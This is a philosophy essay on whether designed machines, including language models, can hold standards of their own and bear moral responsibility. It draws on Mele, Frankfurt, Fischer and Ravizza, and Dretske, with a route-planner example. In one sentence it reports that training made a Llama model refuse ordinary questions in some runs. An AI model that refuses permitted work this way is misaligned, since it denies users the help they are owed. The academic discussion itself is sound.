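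Arguments that robots cannot be responsible often point to something current robots seem to lack, such as consciousness or the ability to reflect on their own values. Roboticists can answer that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, avoid this exchange by assuming that robots have every capacity moral agency requires, including emotions. They argue that a robot might still not be autonomous, because engineers gave it those capacities in a way that resembles what the brainwashers did to Beth.

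Hakli and Mäkelä rely on Mele's account of compelled values. On this account, a person does not authentically hold a value if something other than the person compelled it, and a value is compelled only if the person can't get rid of it or greatly weaken it. Mele applies this to values that are present from the start, as when a devil creates someone who can never give up certain values. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in the same position. A robot won't act or even learn without an objective, so its designers have to supply one. In reinforcement learning, for example, the objective is the reward function, the rule that scores the robot's behaviour. They contrast the robot with a soldier's son who takes on his father's values and becomes a mercenary, but after years of killing gives up nearly everything he believed in and campaigns for peace.

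Yet people also start out with values they did not choose. Babies dislike pain, and that dislike influences what they learn long before they can reflect on it. Hakli and Mäkelä say that a compelled value does not have to come from an agent, so they can't exempt people on the ground that evolution has no intentions. If every action based on a value one can't give up lacks autonomy, many human actions lack it too.

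Mele's own example raises another difficulty. He specifies that any values Ernie can't shed play no role in motivating his action, so that Ernie meets the conditions Mele thinks a compatibilist should accept. A robot that could revise the goals it acted on might also meet those conditions. The argument would then apply to robots with permanent goals, but not to every robot made by engineers.

It is also unclear how the point about reward functions applies to language models. Training uses rewards to adjust the weights, but a model in normal use does not calculate its reward before answering. Any goal it has must be encoded in the weights, which further training can change. But the model usually can't start that training itself, so it may still be unable to get rid of the goal.

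Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, also likens design to manipulation. Suppose that X secretly limits Y to actions that harm Z. Y can still choose between stealing Z's identity and ruining Z's reputation, and he is responsible if he does what he genuinely wants. If X instead controls Y's beliefs and desires, so that Y can't conceive of doing anything but harming Z, Y isn't responsible. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this covert nonconstraining control, in which the victim acts on his own desires but someone else has decided what they are. Courtenage argues that design does the same to machines, because the makers need assurance that the machine will pursue their goal.

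In Courtenage's view, a machine can't escape its design by choosing at random, because the design determines when it chooses randomly and which options it has. It can't escape by rewriting its own code either, because it judges each change by the standard its design gave it. Companies also have designs, but he exempts them because they consist of people whose wills the design does not control. For instance, board members who come to care about the environment can change the company's policy.

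Courtenage's argument about rewriting code also seems to apply to people, who revise their values using standards that ultimately come from ones they didn't choose. He could reply that nobody planned the standards people start with. But then his objection depends on how closely a plan controls the result, which varies from plan to plan.

He concedes as much in the case of weak design. A robot might be given the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself, and have to learn from happy people how to do this. Its designers would have influenced it without closely controlling its choices, and he allows that it might be free enough to be responsible. He compares their influence to that of teachers but does not say how weak a design has to be to allow this.

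A large language model doesn't fit neatly into either category. Its makers choose the training method and the data, but most of the people who wrote the text had their own purposes. The makers can then train the model towards a narrow goal or a broad one.

Hakli and Mäkelä, and also Courtenage, ask whether a machine can be responsible for what it does. Whether it can accept a claim is a separate question, because people can judge by a standard without being responsible for having it. Even people who deny that Ernie is free can agree that he considers reasons and judges an action to be best, since that is part of the story. Likewise, if a colleague finds a mistake in one of brainwashed Beth's proofs and she sees that he is right, she accepts the correction, even though she is at work on a Sunday because of the dean.

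### What would make a standard the system's own

On Harry Frankfurt's view, it doesn't matter where a standard came from. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), he contrasted an unwilling addict, who wants a drug but wants not to act on that desire, with a willing addict, who is happy to have the desire. A desire is your own if you endorse it through a higher-order desire, as the willing addict does. In a passage that Gudmunsen quotes, Frankfurt wrote that "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts". Beth's new values would therefore be her own.

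A programmer could easily imitate this structure. The route planner might check once a month whether its threshold had saved drivers time, and keep the threshold if it had. But the programmer would have written the check too. The philosopher Gary Watson raised a similar problem for people in 1975, asking why a higher-level desire should represent what someone really wants better than any other desire does. It is also hard to tell whether a trained language model endorses anything. It can say that it does, but Lindsey was able to make a model claim a planted word as its own.

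Fischer and Ravizza require the agent to have taken responsibility for the mechanism behind the action. A child does this by gradually learning that her choices have effects and coming to accept that other people may fairly praise or resent her for them. This view of herself has to be based on evidence, such as what happens when she breaks something and how her parents react. In Pereboom's first two cases, Fischer holds that the mechanism behind Plum's decision isn't Plum's own when neuroscientists manipulate him as an adult, but can still be his own when they program him from the start.

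By this test, writing "I am responsible" into a program achieves nothing, because the program has no evidence for it. A language model can learn from text about people to describe itself as responsible, but that text is not good evidence about the model. A system that kept a record of its decisions and their consequences could base its view of itself on better evidence.

Mele's condition concerns changes that bypass a person's ability to assess and revise her own values. The dean first tried to persuade Beth, which left the judgement to her, but the brainwashers then bypassed that ability. Engineers can't bypass a model's ability to appraise claims when they first train it, because it doesn't have one yet, but they can when they retrain it. Suppose a chatbot already distinguishes good evidence from bad, and its makers want it to stop recommending a medicine. They could show it a trial in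 which the medicine failed, or adjust its weights until it no longer mentioned the medicine. Adjusting the weights is closer to what happened to Beth, because it doesn't rely on the chatbot's appraisal of the evidence, as showing it the trial would.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the American philosopher Fred Dretske held that what an internal state represents explains a system's behaviour, in the way that a person's beliefs do, only if the state came to control that behaviour through learning. In many thermostats, a metal strip bends as the room cools and switches on the heating. The strip controls the heating because an engineer knew that the bend would indicate the temperature and connected it to the switch. By contrast, a bird that has been sick after eating a monarch butterfly avoids butterflies that look like it. The sight now controls the bird's behaviour because of what it indicated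 in the bird's own experience.

The planner's stored ratio of 99 for the highway authority is like the metal strip, but a programmer could let the planner learn the ratio instead. Suppose that over 450 days it compares each report with what drivers find at the bridge. The authority reports a closure on 45 of the 50 days when the bridge is closed, and on 2 of the 400 days when it is open. The planner divides the first rate, 90%, by the second, 0.5%, and sets the ratio at 180. A single report now raises the odds of a closure from 0.25 to 45, and the probability from 0.2 to 0.98. The account that announces a closure every morning gets a ratio of 1. The programmer wrote the learning rule but chose neither ratio, and the planner now gives weight to the authority's reports because they have proved to be good evidence of closures.

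Training similarly strengthens the connections in a neural network that help it predict text or earn rewards. But an outside procedure makes the adjustments, often before the model has talked with any user. Dretske's condition does not clearly settle whether to say that the model has learned or that its trainers have built it by an unusual method.

| What owning a standard requires | Hand-written rules | Training | Revision during use |
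|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: endorsing it at a higher level | Only if the programmer adds a higher-level check | Possible, but the model's own statements are weak evidence | Yes, if the system assesses the standard before keeping or changing it |
| Fischer and Ravizza: taking responsibility, based on evidence | No | Doubtful, if the model only repeats what people say about themselves | Possible, if the system learns from the effects of its decisions |
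| Mele: no compelled values | No, if the system can never shed them | Doubtful, especially if retraining overrides an existing ability to appraise claims | Yes for what it can revise, but not for a permanent goal |
| Dretske: learning gives a state its role | No | Arguable | Yes, if the system learns from results |

None of the four conditions excludes every system that has a designer, but some would be much harder to meet than others. Frankfurt's condition requires the right internal structure, which engineers could in principle copy from an existing system. Fischer and Ravizza's requires a system that understands its place among other agents, and Mele's requires one that can give up the goals its makers chose. Gudmunsen's condition about causal sources is harder still to meet, because engineers would have to give up much of their control over what the system does.

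A standard can also be partly the system's own. The route planner that compares delays has no stored threshold. It chose the detour when the probability that the bridge was closed was above 0.9. After roadworks made turning back at a closed bridge slower, it chose the detour above 0.3. The programmer supplied the goal of saving time, but the planner derives the standard it applies to each report from that goal and the current delays.

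### What the parameters settle and what the designer intended

Diana's creation does exactly what she intended, but an engineer's creation often does not, even though its parameters, state and input determine everything it does. For example, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did not intend their resistance training to make Llama-3.1-70B refuse to answer questions, but in some runs it did.

Designers may also want a system to reach verdicts they would not have reached themselves. For example, a chess programmer can lose to her own program. She intended it to play well, but she did not choose the move that beat her, and she may not understand why it was good until several moves later.

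Departing from its designer's intentions doesn't show that a system has a standard of its own. If a typing error makes the planner ignore the highway authority's reports, nobody would call this independent judgement. If Fischer is right that Diana's intentions do not take away Ernie's responsibility, then an engineer's failure to intend a behaviour is no reason to consider a machine more independent.

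But the typing error does count against the claim that the planner's verdicts are really its programmer's. The planner rejects the authority's report and sends drivers towards a closed bridge. The programmer is responsible for the mistake, but he did not reject the report, and he would have believed it if he had seen it.
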